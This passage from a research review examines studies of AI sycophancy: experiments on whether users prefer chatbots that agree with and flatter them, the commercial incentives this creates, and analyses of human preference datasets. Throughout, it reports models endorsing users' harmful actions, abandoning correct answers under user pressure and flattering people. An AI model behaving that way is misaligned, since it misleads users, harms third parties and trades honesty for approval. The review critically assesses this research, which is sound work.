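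Participants still preferred agreement when the tone was plain (first column of the table), so warm wording can't account for the preference. In the friendly tone, the preprint's estimates show the advantage of agreement falling from 0.64 to about 0.2 points for quality and from 0.83 to about 0.3 for the likelihood of returning, and almost vanishing for trust in the system's morals. The smaller figures are uncertain, and the journal article treats only the change in moral trust as statistically reliable. The friendly fault-finding answer also said that the poster probably hadn't meant to upset anyone, so it was slightly milder in content as well as warmer.

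Tone had no detectable effect on whether participants thought they had been right or wanted to make amends. Friendly criticism seems to have changed their minds about as well as cold criticism did, and it may have lowered the system's ratings much less. Cheng and colleagues conclude that changing a model's style won't protect users from bad agreement. But their results also suggest that a developer could have a model disagree with users without losing much of their approval.

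The stated source of an answer also affected its ratings. Participants who believed that a person had written the answer rated its quality 0.64 points higher than those who believed an AI had. Yet agreement influenced both groups' judgments about equally, including how sure they were that they were right.

If users could tell that an answer was one-sided, they might correct for it. To see whether they could tell, Cheng and colleagues examined the reflections participants wrote after the live chat. Participants described the agreeing model as objective or unbiased in 7% of reflections and the fault-finding model in 8%. This is weak evidence that users found the two equally objective, because more than 90% of participants in each group didn't mention objectivity. In the second experiment, the researchers asked about objectivity directly and found that agreement had a stronger effect on people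 who thought the adviser was objective.

### Political conversations

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, found a similar preference in political conversations. Across three experiments with 3,285 participants, four political topics and four language models, people consistently preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged their beliefs, and chose to interact with the agreeable ones more often.

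*Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"* (Hedrih, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,083 Americans had a short discussion with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to affirm their view, and another with a chatbot instructed to question it and introduce other perspectives. A third group discussed gun control with the default model, and a fourth talked about owning cats and dogs. A second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

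Rathje and colleagues recorded participants' opinions before and after the conversation and could therefore measure shifts in either direction, which Cheng and colleagues could not. Agreeable chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, and disagreeable ones made them less so.

Greater certainty about abortion isn't necessarily a mistake, because no experiment can settle who is right. The effect on how people see themselves is easier to judge. After talking to an agreeable chatbot, people rated themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy, though a few minutes of agreement about healthcare is no evidence of either.

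Participants also saw the agreeable chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, although the researchers had told both kinds which side to take. This result is clearer than the reflections in the live-chat experiment. As with Byrne's students, vanity may not be the reason, but people who can't see bias in their own favour won't mark an answer down for it.

The third experiment tested the effects of one-sided facts and validation separately. Some versions of the chatbot supplied facts on one side of the issue, while others only validated or disagreed, without giving facts. The changes in attitude came mainly from the one-sided facts, and people's enjoyment came mainly from the validation. If this holds more widely, a chatbot could keep most of what users enjoy while avoiding most of what misleads them. For example, it might tell a user that it is reasonable to care about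 gun crime, and then give the evidence on both sides.

People who only read such conversations are less impressed by agreement. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, nearly 600 participants read conversations from Rathje's research and rated the chatbot. They tended to think well of it if they found it enthusiastic, and badly of it if they found it flattering and eager to please. Uncritical agreement was not clearly linked to either opinion. This fits the difference between targets and onlookers in research on human flattery.

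### From ratings to a commercial incentive

Cheng and colleagues argue that companies have a financial reason not to reduce sycophancy. Companies adjust their models to please users in the short term and benefit when users come back. If agreement improves both ratings and users' wish to return, a company that picks the version that does better on these measures will tend to pick the more agreeable one, even if nobody there wants a model that flatters. Users won't complain about advice they consider fair, and some of the harm falls on people outside the conversation who give no rating, such as the sister-in-law who never gets an apology.

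Cheng and colleagues think this process has probably already shifted models towards appeasement. They doubt market forces will correct it, and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release.

The argument is plausible, but some of its steps go beyond what the experiments tested. Participants said how likely they were to use the system again, but the experiments did not track whether they did. People also choose an AI system for its accuracy, speed and price, and half a point on a seven-point scale may matter little by comparison. A programmer whose code fails because a chatbot approved a bad design has a good reason to switch.

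The models also differed more than one would expect if competition for the same users pushed every company equally hard in the same direction. In the preprint's counts, GPT-4o endorsed 67% of the harmful actions on which it took a clear position, compared with 29% for Claude and 25% for Gemini. Most answers took no clear position, so the exact percentages should be read with some caution, but the differences suggest that developers have considerable freedom over how often their models endorse such actions.

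Too much agreement can also damage a company. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* cites OpenAI's recall of an overly sycophantic model update, and warns of legal and financial consequences if users stop trusting AI systems to be honest. These risks would limit extreme agreement, but would do less to limit the milder kind in these experiments, which most users would probably not recognise as sycophancy.

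### Liking agreement or disliking criticism

The main objection to this evidence is that it doesn't separate a reward for agreement from a penalty for criticism. Cheng and colleagues compared an agreeing model with one instructed to find fault, and Rathje and colleagues report that people preferred agreeable chatbots to ones that challenged them. The gap in ratings that Cheng and colleagues measured therefore combines how much users prefer agreement to a neutral answer with how much they prefer a neutral answer to criticism. If users would rate a neutral model almost as highly as an agreeing one, the gap would mostly reflect their dislike of hearing they were wrong. A developer could then make a model much less agreeable with little loss in ratings, as long as it didn't scold people.

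The political experiments offer slight evidence for this view. According to Particle.news' *New Studies Find Sycophantic Chatbots Boost User Certainty as Disempowerment Cases Rise*, the disagreeable chatbots lowered people's enjoyment and their intention to use the chatbot again. But the news summary isn't very reliable, since it contradicts the researchers' abstract on whether those chatbots made attitudes less extreme.

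Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition. When they tried neutral answers, readers often took them as quiet approval. For example, a user who describes shouting at a flatmate and gets only tips on sharing housework may well conclude that the shouting was fine.

They also reply in part by testing the default GPT-4o and GPT-5 on the same conversation histories from the live chat. Both endorsed users' actions about as often as the agreeing model did, so the agreeing model was close to what people were already using. But the fault-finding model was not a realistic replacement, because a company that wanted to reduce sycophancy would build a model that criticises users who are in the wrong and supports those who are in the right. No group in the experiment talked to such a model.

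Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, supplied the missing neutral condition. Cheng and Lee, who had worked on the *Science* experiments, were co-authors, so this wasn't an independent check. The team ran five studies with 3,075 participants, all using GPT-4o. One version had instructions to agree with the user and support their views. For the neutral version, GPT-4o answered without instructions about which side to take, and a second step removed any remaining validating or affirming language.

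In one study, 391 people each discussed a personal situation with one of two versions of an AI. Those who used the agreeing version rated it higher for emotional support, by a standardized difference of 0.54, and for recognising their strengths, by 0.73. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07, indistinguishable from zero. Gordon's meta-analysis of ingratiation found a similar pattern.

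In another study, 500 people had a short conversation with each of three unlabelled versions of an AI, which were agreeing, neutral and challenging. They then picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to, and 54.6% chose the agreeing version, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely than other participants to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging version more often said that it gave the most objective advice. Many users therefore want agreement for its own sake, and not only to avoid criticism, although nearly half preferred another version when they could compare all three.

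The preference also lasted throughout a three-week study of 1,364 people. Those in the AI groups each had 12 conversations, on topics the researchers chose because the user might be acting unwisely. Participants with the agreeing version consistently found it more helpful than those with the neutral or challenging version found theirs, and they felt better afterwards. They also felt increasingly understood over the three weeks. They showed no sign of tiring of the agreement, at least when discussing a series of topics with a chatbot that didn't remember earlier conversations.

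The neutral version may be blander than any chatbot a company would sell, because the researchers removed all validation from it. Ordinary chatbots offer some validation, as would a friend giving balanced advice. Users could therefore have preferred the agreeing version partly for its normal warmth, even though the versions had the same instructions about tone.

When the agreeing version is compared with a neutral one, the evidence that it harms users' judgment is weaker than the evidence that users prefer it. During the three weeks, people with the agreeing version were more certain of their views than those with the challenging version, but not detectably more certain than those with the neutral one. Their intellectual humility was also no lower. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the agreeing version did not make them blame the other person in a conflict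 more or consider that person's perspective less. Much of the increase in certainty that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore come from the comparison with the fault-finding model, which made people doubt themselves.

Ibrahim and colleagues did find another kind of harm. After three weeks, people who used the agreeing version were slightly less satisfied with their real-life social interactions than those who used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 out of 7). They were also nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. The agreeing version's advice was more self-centred and less considerate of others than the neutral version's, and people reported a stronger intention to follow it.

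## The view that flattery raises ratings only up to a point

The experiments described so far mostly compared an agreeing AI with one that found fault or stayed neutral. They show that people like some agreement, but not whether they would like more. A user who likes being told they handled a quarrel well may find it absurd to be told they handled it with extraordinary wisdom. Since 2024, several studies have varied how heavily an AI flatters people, or varied praise and agreement separately. Their results suggest that extra flattery eventually stops improving people's opinion of the AI, and can lower it.

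### Five levels of support

Yu and Rau used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to write answers, at five levels of support, to descriptions of conflicts. A critical answer challenges the user's view, and a neutral one takes no side. An affirmative answer supports the user politely and within limits. A sycophantic answer sides with the user and praises them, and a "hyper-sycophantic" one glorifies their view in effusive, deferential language. Three specialists in human-computer interaction checked that the levels were distinguishable.

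Participants read a series of conflicts, each followed by an AI answer, and rated the AI on seven-point scales. There were 501 valid responses about personal conflicts and 502 about conflicts at work.

Participants found the answers more sycophantic as the level of support rose, with an especially sharp increase between the affirmative and sycophantic answers. Trust and perceived competence rose from the critical answers to the neutral or affirmative ones and then fell. The fall was clearest for work conflicts and for disagreements about tasks and decisions. Yu and Rau suggest that mild support makes an AI seem considerate but capable of analysis, while heavy support makes it seem biased and too eager to please.

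The effect on trust was small, though. A rough calculation from the reported test statistics suggests that the level of support explained about a quarter of the variation in how sycophantic an answer seemed, but only 2 or 3% of the variation in trust and competence.

Warmth ratings followed a similar curve in most conditions, lowest for critical answers and highest for affirmative ones. But in personal conflicts about relationships, they rose again at the most effusive level. Someone hurt by a friend may take extravagant support as a sign of loyalty, even if they wouldn't rely on it to understand the conflict.

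The study didn't measure participants' overall ratings or whether they would return, so it can't show how they would weigh extra warmth against lost competence when choosing between a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down. Participants also rated trust alongside statements such as "This AI assistant seemed to be siding with me just to please me", which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary users. Praise and agreement increased together across the five levels, so the study can't show which of them people objected to.

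### Making a default model more flattering

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* started from a default model, GPT-5.4-mini, and gave it three alternative sets of instructions. The objective version had to judge claims on their merits and keep its position unless the user offered new evidence. The mildly sycophantic version had to affirm what was reasonable in the user's view before gently raising any concerns. The heavily sycophantic version had to agree even when it had doubts and never say the user was wrong.

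Two hundred Americans each talked with one of the four versions about three policies: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion, they rated on five-point scales how much they agreed with statements such as "The LLM treated my viewpoint respectfully."

The objective version scored 0.78 points lower than the default on respect, 0.64 lower on satisfaction and 0.52 lower on trust. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of the three. The table shows these ratings alongside how the four versions behaved in separate automated tests. The rating differences for the two sycophantic versions come from subtracting the published comparisons from each other.

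| | Objective | Default | Mildly sycophantic | Heavily sycophantic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validates the user | 50% | 78% | 94% | 94% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 20% | 50% | 59% | 72% |
| Clears both people when each tells their side of a dispute | 19% | 25% | 41% | 63% |
| Answers correctly after repeated pressure from the user | 82% | 60% | 45% | 9% |
| Respect, compared with the default | −0.78 | 0 | −0.07 | +0.03 |
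| Satisfaction, compared with the default | −0.64 | 0 | −0.17 | −0.12 |

The researchers suggest that the default was already so agreeable that more flattery added little. In another test, the models gave feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without the user saying "I really like" the piece. When one version of the feedback was more positive, it was the one with the user's comment in 95% of comparisons for the default, against 92% and 90% for the two sycophantic versions. The default rate was already so high that instructions to flatter could hardly raise it.

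The rating scale may also have created part of the ceiling. The default averaged 4.41 out of 5 for satisfaction, so no version could have beaten it by more than 0.59 points. Participants who had already given the default the top score could not rate another version higher. With about 50 people using each version, the study could also have missed a quarter-point gain in respect. The data are therefore stronger evidence against a large benefit from extra flattery than against a small one.

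The low ratings of the objective version are also hard to interpret. Its instructions were to point out flawed assumptions even when the user hadn't asked, skip unnecessary praise and stop once it had made its point, whereas the sycophantic versions were told to be warm. Participants may therefore have disliked the objective version's disagreement, its brusque manner or both, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the two effects.

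### Accuracy and approval came from different tasks

Judging by the accuracy figures in the table, people seem to prefer a less truthful assistant. The objective version received the lowest ratings, even though it gave the correct answer under pressure 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the default, 44.7% for the mildly sycophantic version and 8.7% for the heavily sycophantic one.

But the accuracy figures come from TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to test whether models repeat common falsehoods. A simulated user repeatedly argued for a different answer, and the score is how often the model was right at the end. On another test, which put no pressure on the models, all four versions answered 53 to 54% of questions correctly, so the instructions changed how easily the model changed its answers under pressure but had almost no effect on its knowledge.

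The ratings come from discussions of policies such as the four-day week, where there was no agreed answer. Participants might have trusted the heavily sycophantic version much less if they had watched it give up a correct answer as soon as they objected. The researchers accept that their data don't show whether users would prefer the less accurate answers.

In the second experiment, 198 participants each drafted two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They then revised each email after at least two rounds of feedback from one of the four versions. An AI grader scored the drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which version had given the feedback.

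The emails improved by about 0.3 points on average, with no detectable difference in final quality between the versions. People who used the objective version added about 15 words to their drafts, compared with 7 to 9 for the others, but the extra revision had no measurable benefit. The task may have been too easy to reveal any harm from flattery, since 64% of participants described their English writing as advanced. The paper reports ratings of the assistant only for the policy discussions, so it can't show whether people who want a better email rate an AI lower for flattering them.

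### Praise and agreement together

Sun and Wang (2026), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, varied praise and agreement separately. In their experiment, 224 people talked with a version of GPT-4o about driverless cars, a subject on which an earlier survey had shown opinion to be fairly evenly divided. Every conversation began with a balanced overview of benefits and concerns, and then the AI asked for the participant's opinion. In half the conversations it adapted to that opinion, for example by mentioning only the risks to a sceptic, while in the rest it kept presenting both sides. It also either praised the participant ("That's an excellent point!") or stayed neutral and professional.

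Participants then judged how authentic the AI was. The items asked whether its answers felt artificial, whether they seemed insincere, and whether the AI was pretending in order to please. On a seven-point scale where higher scores mean more authentic, the averages were:

| | Adapted to the user's opinion | Kept presenting both sides |
|---|---|---|
| Praised the user | 3.55 | 4.03 |
| Neutral manner | 4.09 | 3.71 |

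Agreement made the AI seem less authentic when it came with praise and more authentic when it didn't. Sun and Wang think people accept one friendly signal without much thought but start to suspect a motive when several occur together. Participants were probably quicker to suspect one because they had just seen the AI present both sides, so an abrupt change to "You're absolutely right!" looked like a response to them rather than to the evidence. Jones's ingratiator also risks arousing suspicion when a compliment comes too conveniently.

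Participants' comments support this explanation. Among those whose AI praised and agreed with them, 26 expressed scepticism, and one compared it to a "yes man" whom people don't take seriously. Ten complained that it agreed without adding much to the argument. By contrast, a participant whose AI agreed neutrally thought it did so because he was "making good points", not because of its programming.

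Praise alone gave participants a stronger sense of dealing with a social being, and agreement alone made them less irritated and less inclined to look for flaws. Both effects were associated with greater trust. But when the AI combined praise with agreement, it seemed less authentic, and people who found it less authentic trusted it less.

These results are fairly weak. The overall pattern is statistically significant (p = 0.033), but the reported margins of error suggest that neither the drop with praise nor the rise without it would be significant alone. Participants also perceived only a slight difference in manner, scoring the praising version 4.97 for qualities such as friendliness and encouragement and the neutral version 4.81. The evidence on trust is indirect, because it depends on one statistical link between the AI's behaviour and authenticity and another between authenticity and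 trust.

### An AI that always agrees

*Flattering to Deceive* (Carro, 2024) reported an early result with much cruder flattery. One hundred people answered three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died, giving an initial and then a final answer to each. Between the two answers, they had to consult an AI on the first question and could choose whether to do so on the other two. Half used standard ChatGPT, and half used a version instructed to praise them, support whatever they said and never correct them.

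Forty-seven of the 50 people with standard ChatGPT consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with only 29 of the 50 with the agreeing version. Participants reported their trust before and after the task, and it rose in the first group and fell in the second.

Carro told half of each group the correct answers as they went along, to see whether people distrusted the agreement itself or only the errors it led to. The fall in trust was statistically significant only among those who learned the answers. But of the 16 people who followed the agreeing version throughout without learning the answers, 15 still described it as unreliable or inaccurate, and 12 said this was because it agreed with their beliefs.

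The experiment excluded 70 of its 170 participants, including some for whom the agreeing version had malfunctioned and given accurate answers. This left only the most consistent flattery in the comparison. Carro calls the agreement "highly exaggerated" and can't say whether people objected to its tone or its substance. The task also made the flattery obviously useless, because someone who wants to know when Napoleon died gains nothing from an AI that repeats their guess.

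The earlier example of the tenant and the broken boiler shows why constant agreement loses its value. The user was 80% sure of being right, and agreement from an AI that is correct 90% of the time raised this to about 97%. Suppose the user now suspects that half the time the AI agrees no matter what. It would then agree 95% of the time when the user is right (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9) and 55% of the time when the user is wrong (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1). After hearing it agree, the user should be about 87% sure, which is (0.8 × 0.95) / (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.55). If the AI always agrees, the user should still be only 80% sure.

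Agreement therefore makes an AI seem knowledgeable only while users believe it might have disagreed. Signs that it is trying to please weaken that belief, which may be why trust and perceived competence fell in Yu and Rau's study as the answers became more effusive. This reasoning applies less to warmth, since people can enjoy support without treating it as information.

### How users notice flattery and respond to it

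In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) examined how people discuss sycophancy outside experiments. They collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments written on the Reddit forum r/ChatGPT between July and December 2025, and read a selection closely. Because the forum is public, they paraphrased the quotations they published.

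Stock praise was the easiest sign of flattery to spot. One user complained that ChatGPT opened every reply to a technical question with a compliment, and wanted it to "Just answer the damn question directly." Other users tested for flattery, which took more effort. One who relied on ChatGPT for a start-up proposed deliberately weak business ideas, and ChatGPT supported all of them. Others put the same question to Claude or Gemini, or asked it again with a different slant to see whether the answer changed.

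Most of these checks depend on the user already knowing something or being willing to experiment. A founder can invent a bad business plan to test the model, but a person who has just quarrelled with a sister is unlikely to think to retell the story from the sister's side. In the automated tests described above, the default model cleared both people of blame in a quarter of such disputes, which a user who tells only one side would not discover.

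Users who noticed flattery responded in different ways. Many wrote instructions telling the AI to challenge them, a subject of about 8% of the discussions. Some learned to hide their opinions, for example by asking about the benefits and drawbacks of bananas instead of whether a banana had made them ill. One skipped the compliments and read only the content. Others switched to a competing system or stopped using AI for personal conversations. Only these last two responses would reduce a company's business, and the user who skips the praise may keep giving good ratings.

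Noshin and colleagues describe users who valued the validation and said it had helped them to recognise abuse, manage a mental health crisis or cope with loneliness. In a word count, about 10% of the discussions showed positive sentiment towards sycophancy and about 9.5% showed negative sentiment. Counting emotional words is a crude way to measure opinion, but the result isn't evidence that people who discuss flattery are united against it.

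The sample can't show how many users notice flattery, because the researchers found the posts by searching for 73 related terms. People who think their chatbot is right have little reason to write about sycophancy.

People who read conversations between an AI and somebody else seem to notice sycophancy easily. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, readers gave highly sycophantic chatbots much higher sycophancy scores than less sycophantic ones, with a standardized difference of 2.32. Lower trust in the chatbots and a lower general opinion of them were both associated with a fawning manner, but not with uncritical agreement.

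### Why other experiments found large gains

These results appear to conflict with those of two other groups. Cheng and colleagues found that people trusted an AI more, and intended to use it more, when it took their side, and participants in experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred agreement. Four differences between the studies could explain the apparent conflict.

Yu and Rau's participants only read about a conflict rather than having one, but this difference explains little by itself. Cheng and colleagues found gains both when participants imagined a dispute and when they discussed their own, and the studies of driverless cars, policies and factual questions all used live conversations. Seeing several answers may matter more, since the contrast makes flattery easier to recognise. Yet Ibrahim and colleagues let people try three versions of an AI one after another, and more than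 half still chose the agreeing one.

The subject of the conversation probably matters more. The participants who most clearly preferred agreement were discussing their own dilemmas and might have wanted comfort as well as advice. The studies that found a ceiling mostly used topics in which people had less at stake. In Yu and Rau's study, heavy support did less damage in some personal conflicts than in conflicts at work. A programmer looking for a bug and a person recovering from a divorce may therefore want different amounts of validation, and the same person may want more on some days than on others.

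Most of the evidence also fits an explanation based on how visible the flattery is. People seem to reward agreement that they take for an honest opinion and distrust agreement that looks like an attempt to please them. In the live chats run by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues, the agreeing AI had the same instructions on tone as the others, and it wasn't told to gush. The most effusive answers in Yu and Rau's study were written under instructions to praise lavishly, and the always-agreeing model in Carro's study had such instructions too.

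Fourth, the studies differ in their starting point. Cheng and colleagues' fault-finding model and Ibrahim and colleagues' neutral model were both less agreeable than the default models people normally use, so both studies measured what people gain when an AI moves from below the usual level of agreement to about that level or higher. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* used the same model to measure changes both below and above the default level. Satisfaction rose by 0.64 points from the objective version to the default and did not rise further with either sycophantic version.

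The same users could therefore produce both results. Their ratings may climb as an AI becomes more supportive, level off near the default model's level of support, and fall if the flattery becomes obvious. The default model may already be close to where ratings peak because companies have adjusted it to raise users' ratings.

However, models from different companies may not be at the same point. Yu and Rau had ten current models respond to 20 real conflicts, then used the models to score the answers for sycophancy. GLM-5.1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Doubao Seed 1.8 averaged above 4.3 on the seven-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored lowest. The scores came from AI models whose judgments differ somewhat from people's, but they suggest that a ceiling found with GPT-5.4-mini may not apply to a more reserved model, whose users might still give higher ratings for more support.

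None of these studies compared a default model with a more agreeable but equally restrained one while people discussed their own problems, which would be the best test of the ceiling. If users preferred the more agreeable model in that setting, the ceiling in the policy discussions would reflect the topic or the visible flattery rather than a general limit on how much agreement people want.

A ceiling near the default would discourage companies from making their models more effusive, but it would give them no reason to make the models less agreeable. The objective version was less agreeable and received lower ratings. Removing the compliments while keeping the agreement could make the problem harder to notice. In Sun and Wang's experiment, the version that agreed neutrally seemed the most authentic of the four. Its users were also the most likely to keep or strengthen their original opinion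 (73%, compared with 57% for the neutral version that presented both sides).

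## The view that ratings mostly reward agreement that is warranted

People who compare AI answers may prefer the one that agrees with the user simply because the user is right. If so, ratings are a less likely cause of sycophancy, and developers should look for the cause elsewhere in training. Researchers at Meta took roughly this position in 2026, in reply to an explanation that Anthropic's researchers offered in 2023.

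### The regression that pointed to human preferences

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined what people reward when they choose between answers. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of crowdworkers' choices, on 23 features. These included which answer was more truthful, which was more empathetic, and which better matched the beliefs, biases and preferences the user had stated or implied. A feature counted as +1 if the first answer had more of it, −1 if the second did, and 0 if neither did.

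They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how much each feature affects the choice when all the others are equal. The regression gives each feature a weight, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into the probability that the first answer is chosen. A total of zero gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 0.24 gives 56%. The largest effects of any single feature were about 6 percentage points.

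Matching the user's views was consistently among the most predictive features, although an authoritative tone predicted choices better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen. Together, the features predicted 71.3% of the choices in a separate test set. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the features probably left out little that such a model could learn.

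Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences probably explain part of the sycophancy in AI assistants. But the feature in their regression combines matching a user's beliefs with matching their preferences. If a user mentions being vegetarian, a lentil recipe matches their stated preferences better than a beef stew, and a crowdworker who picks the lentils is rewarding a useful answer. The regression also doesn't measure whether the user's belief was sound. It compares answers that GPT-4 judged equally truthful, which helps with factual claims but not with a user's account of a quarrel.

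### Grading agreement by whether the claim deserves it

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to fill this gap by judging the user's claims as well as the answer, using the validity labels and seven-step scale described earlier. Their grader, the AI model Gemini 3 Flash Preview, also records how open the user seems to disagreement and how much harm wrongly agreeing or wrongly objecting would cause. Fixed rules combine these judgments, so an endorsement that passes when the user's claim is valid can fail when the claim is invalid.

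In one of their examples, a landlord ignored black mould until a tenant's daughter fell ill, and the tenant wants to create several accounts to ruin the landlord's ratings. An answer can call the anger understandable, suggest one honest, documented review, and still pass the test. It fails if it treats the multiple accounts as merely "sharing what happened".

To check the grader, three of the researchers judged 299 answers, first separately and then after discussing their disagreements. The grader matched their majority verdict on 275 answers (92%). In all 24 mismatches, it flagged agreement that the humans considered acceptable. In a second check, it matched labels settled by expert annotators on 92 of 99 answers.

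These results are good, but the discussion probably made the human labels more consistent than independent judgments would have been. These results also concern the yes-or-no verdict on whether agreement was inappropriate, while the paper's main results use the seven-step scale.

### A small preference in three collections

The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each of three collections and kept those in which the user made at least one claim. This left 18,060 examples from HH-RLHF, 12,759 from Chatbot Arena and 10,964 from Community Alignment. Community Alignment shows annotators four answers at a time, so the researchers compared the chosen answer with each of the other three.

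Their main measure is a win-loss margin, which is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more validating than the other answer, minus the share in which it was less validating. A margin of zero means no preference either way.

| Preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More validating | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally validating | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
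| Less validating | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |
| Win-loss margin | +10.6% | +8.6% | +1.5% |

The margins are small partly because the two answers often offer the same amount of agreement, and such ties can't show whether a rater likes agreement. With ties excluded, the more validating answer won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% in Community Alignment. The HH-RLHF figure is close to the largest effects in Sharma and colleagues' regression, so the two papers hardly disagree about the size of the preference in Anthropic's data, though they do disagree about whether it is a preference for sycophancy.

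Cheng and colleagues also analysed preference data using ELEPHANT, their test of social sycophancy in personal advice. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report that Cheng's team found preferred answers in four datasets to be significantly more sycophantic than rejected ones, but only by small amounts. ELEPHANT measures behaviour such as reassuring users or accepting their framing, without checking whether a particular user's claim deserved it, so the result is compatible with raters rewarding either warranted agreement or flattery.

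### Valid claims and invalid ones

If raters mostly reward warranted agreement, the margin should be large when the user's claim is valid and small or negative when it is invalid. The table shows some of the margins Bhattacharjee and colleagues report for different kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
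| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |

HH-RLHF and Community Alignment fit the prediction fairly well. In Chatbot Arena, however, the preference for validation was strongest when the user made an invalid moral claim. This is a problem for the view, because Chatbot Arena's voters, unlike HH-RLHF's crowdworkers, usually ask their own questions.

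The +23.4% is imprecise. The paper states only that each published group contains more than 100 comparisons. With 100, the margin of error would be about 15 points either way, which would still leave a clear preference for agreement. The label is also rough, because each conversation is labelled by its least valid claim, and conversations from Chatbot Arena contain about 2.5 claims on average. The group may therefore include people who got a fact wrong and separately expressed a reasonable moral opinion.

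The user's attitude mattered too. When Chatbot Arena's users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the margin was −3.5%, so they slightly preferred the more challenging answer. When they made a valid claim and did not seem open to criticism, the margin was +21.8%. Users who ask whether they are wrong may want an honest answer.

Among Community Alignment's American annotators, the margin was +10.1% on invalid factual claims and only +3.4% on valid ones, the opposite of what the view predicts. But the first figure comes from 375 comparisons, which represent only about 125 choices. The difference between the two figures is within the margin of error, so it is weak evidence against the view.

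Another result from Bhattacharjee and colleagues tests the view more directly. They counted the pairs in which the grader flagged exactly one answer for inappropriate agreement. From their counts, Chatbot Arena's voters chose the flagged answer about 55% of the time, HH-RLHF's crowdworkers 58% and Community Alignment's annotators 50%. When exactly one answer wrongly challenged a valid claim, they chose it only 26%, 41% and 39% of the time, respectively.

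Raters therefore disliked unwarranted criticism but did not, on the whole, dislike unwarranted agreement. This supports part of the Meta researchers' argument, because some of the overall preference for agreeable answers comes from people reasonably rejecting answers that wrongly contradict them. It doesn't show that raters can be relied on to give sycophantic answers lower ratings. Many raters may have accepted the agreement because they didn't know the claim was wrong, rather than because they wanted flattery, but a reward model trained on their choices would receive the same data in both cases.

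### How far to trust the grader and the data

An AI grader might have misjudged which answers were validating. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had two other models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro, grade many of the same pairs. The overall margins stayed positive under every grader, ranging from 7.1% to 10.6% for HH-RLHF, 8.6% to 10.2% for Chatbot Arena, and 1.5% to 3.4% for Community Alignment.

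But the graders often disagreed about individual pairs. Any two of them agreed on which answer was more validating, or that the two were tied, only 54% to 61% of the time. Random mistakes like these pull a margin towards zero, so the real preference may be somewhat stronger than the published one. The paper's check also covers only the overall margins, so the figures for valid and invalid claims still depend on the original grader.

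Mistakes that all the graders share are harder to detect. If a user repeats a popular misconception that the graders also believe, the graders will count an answer that agrees with the user as warranted. That would make the raters look more discerning than they were.

Unlike the earlier regression, the margin also doesn't control for an answer's other qualities. The two answers in Chatbot Arena usually come from different models. If the more capable model is also more agreeable, voters who choose it for its competence will appear to be choosing agreement.

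The kind of conversation also matters. About 92% of the HH-RLHF examples contain a factual claim and only 13% a moral or interpersonal one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't extend to advice or questions of taste and values where there is no reference answer. The earlier experiments by Cheng and colleagues and by Ibrahim and colleagues found that people liked having an AI on their side in those conversations, so both sets of results may be right.

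HH-RLHF dates from 2022, and its answers came from much weaker models than people use now. Agreement may hardly matter when one of two answers is badly confused, because the rater's choice is easy, but it could tip the choice more often when both answers are competent. Current models may also be so uniformly agreeable that their answers differ less in this respect, so it isn't clear which way the age of the data biases the result. None of the three collections consists of thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings from a consumer chat app.

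Meta has an interest in finding that human feedback is mostly sound, because it trains on people's reactions in its own products. Three of the researchers, Yasha Sheynin, Smitha Milli and Maximilian Nickel, also helped to create Community Alignment, the dataset that comes out best. The paper recommends recruiting annotators who better represent the public and sampling for diversity, much as that dataset does. However, the researchers published the unfavourable figure from Chatbot Arena and released their code, so others can repeat the analysis.

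### Rubrics and user profiles as other causes

If human choices are only a weak source of sycophancy, something else must make models so agreeable. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested two possible causes. The first is the AI judge, a model that replaces human raters in training and scores answers against a written rubric.

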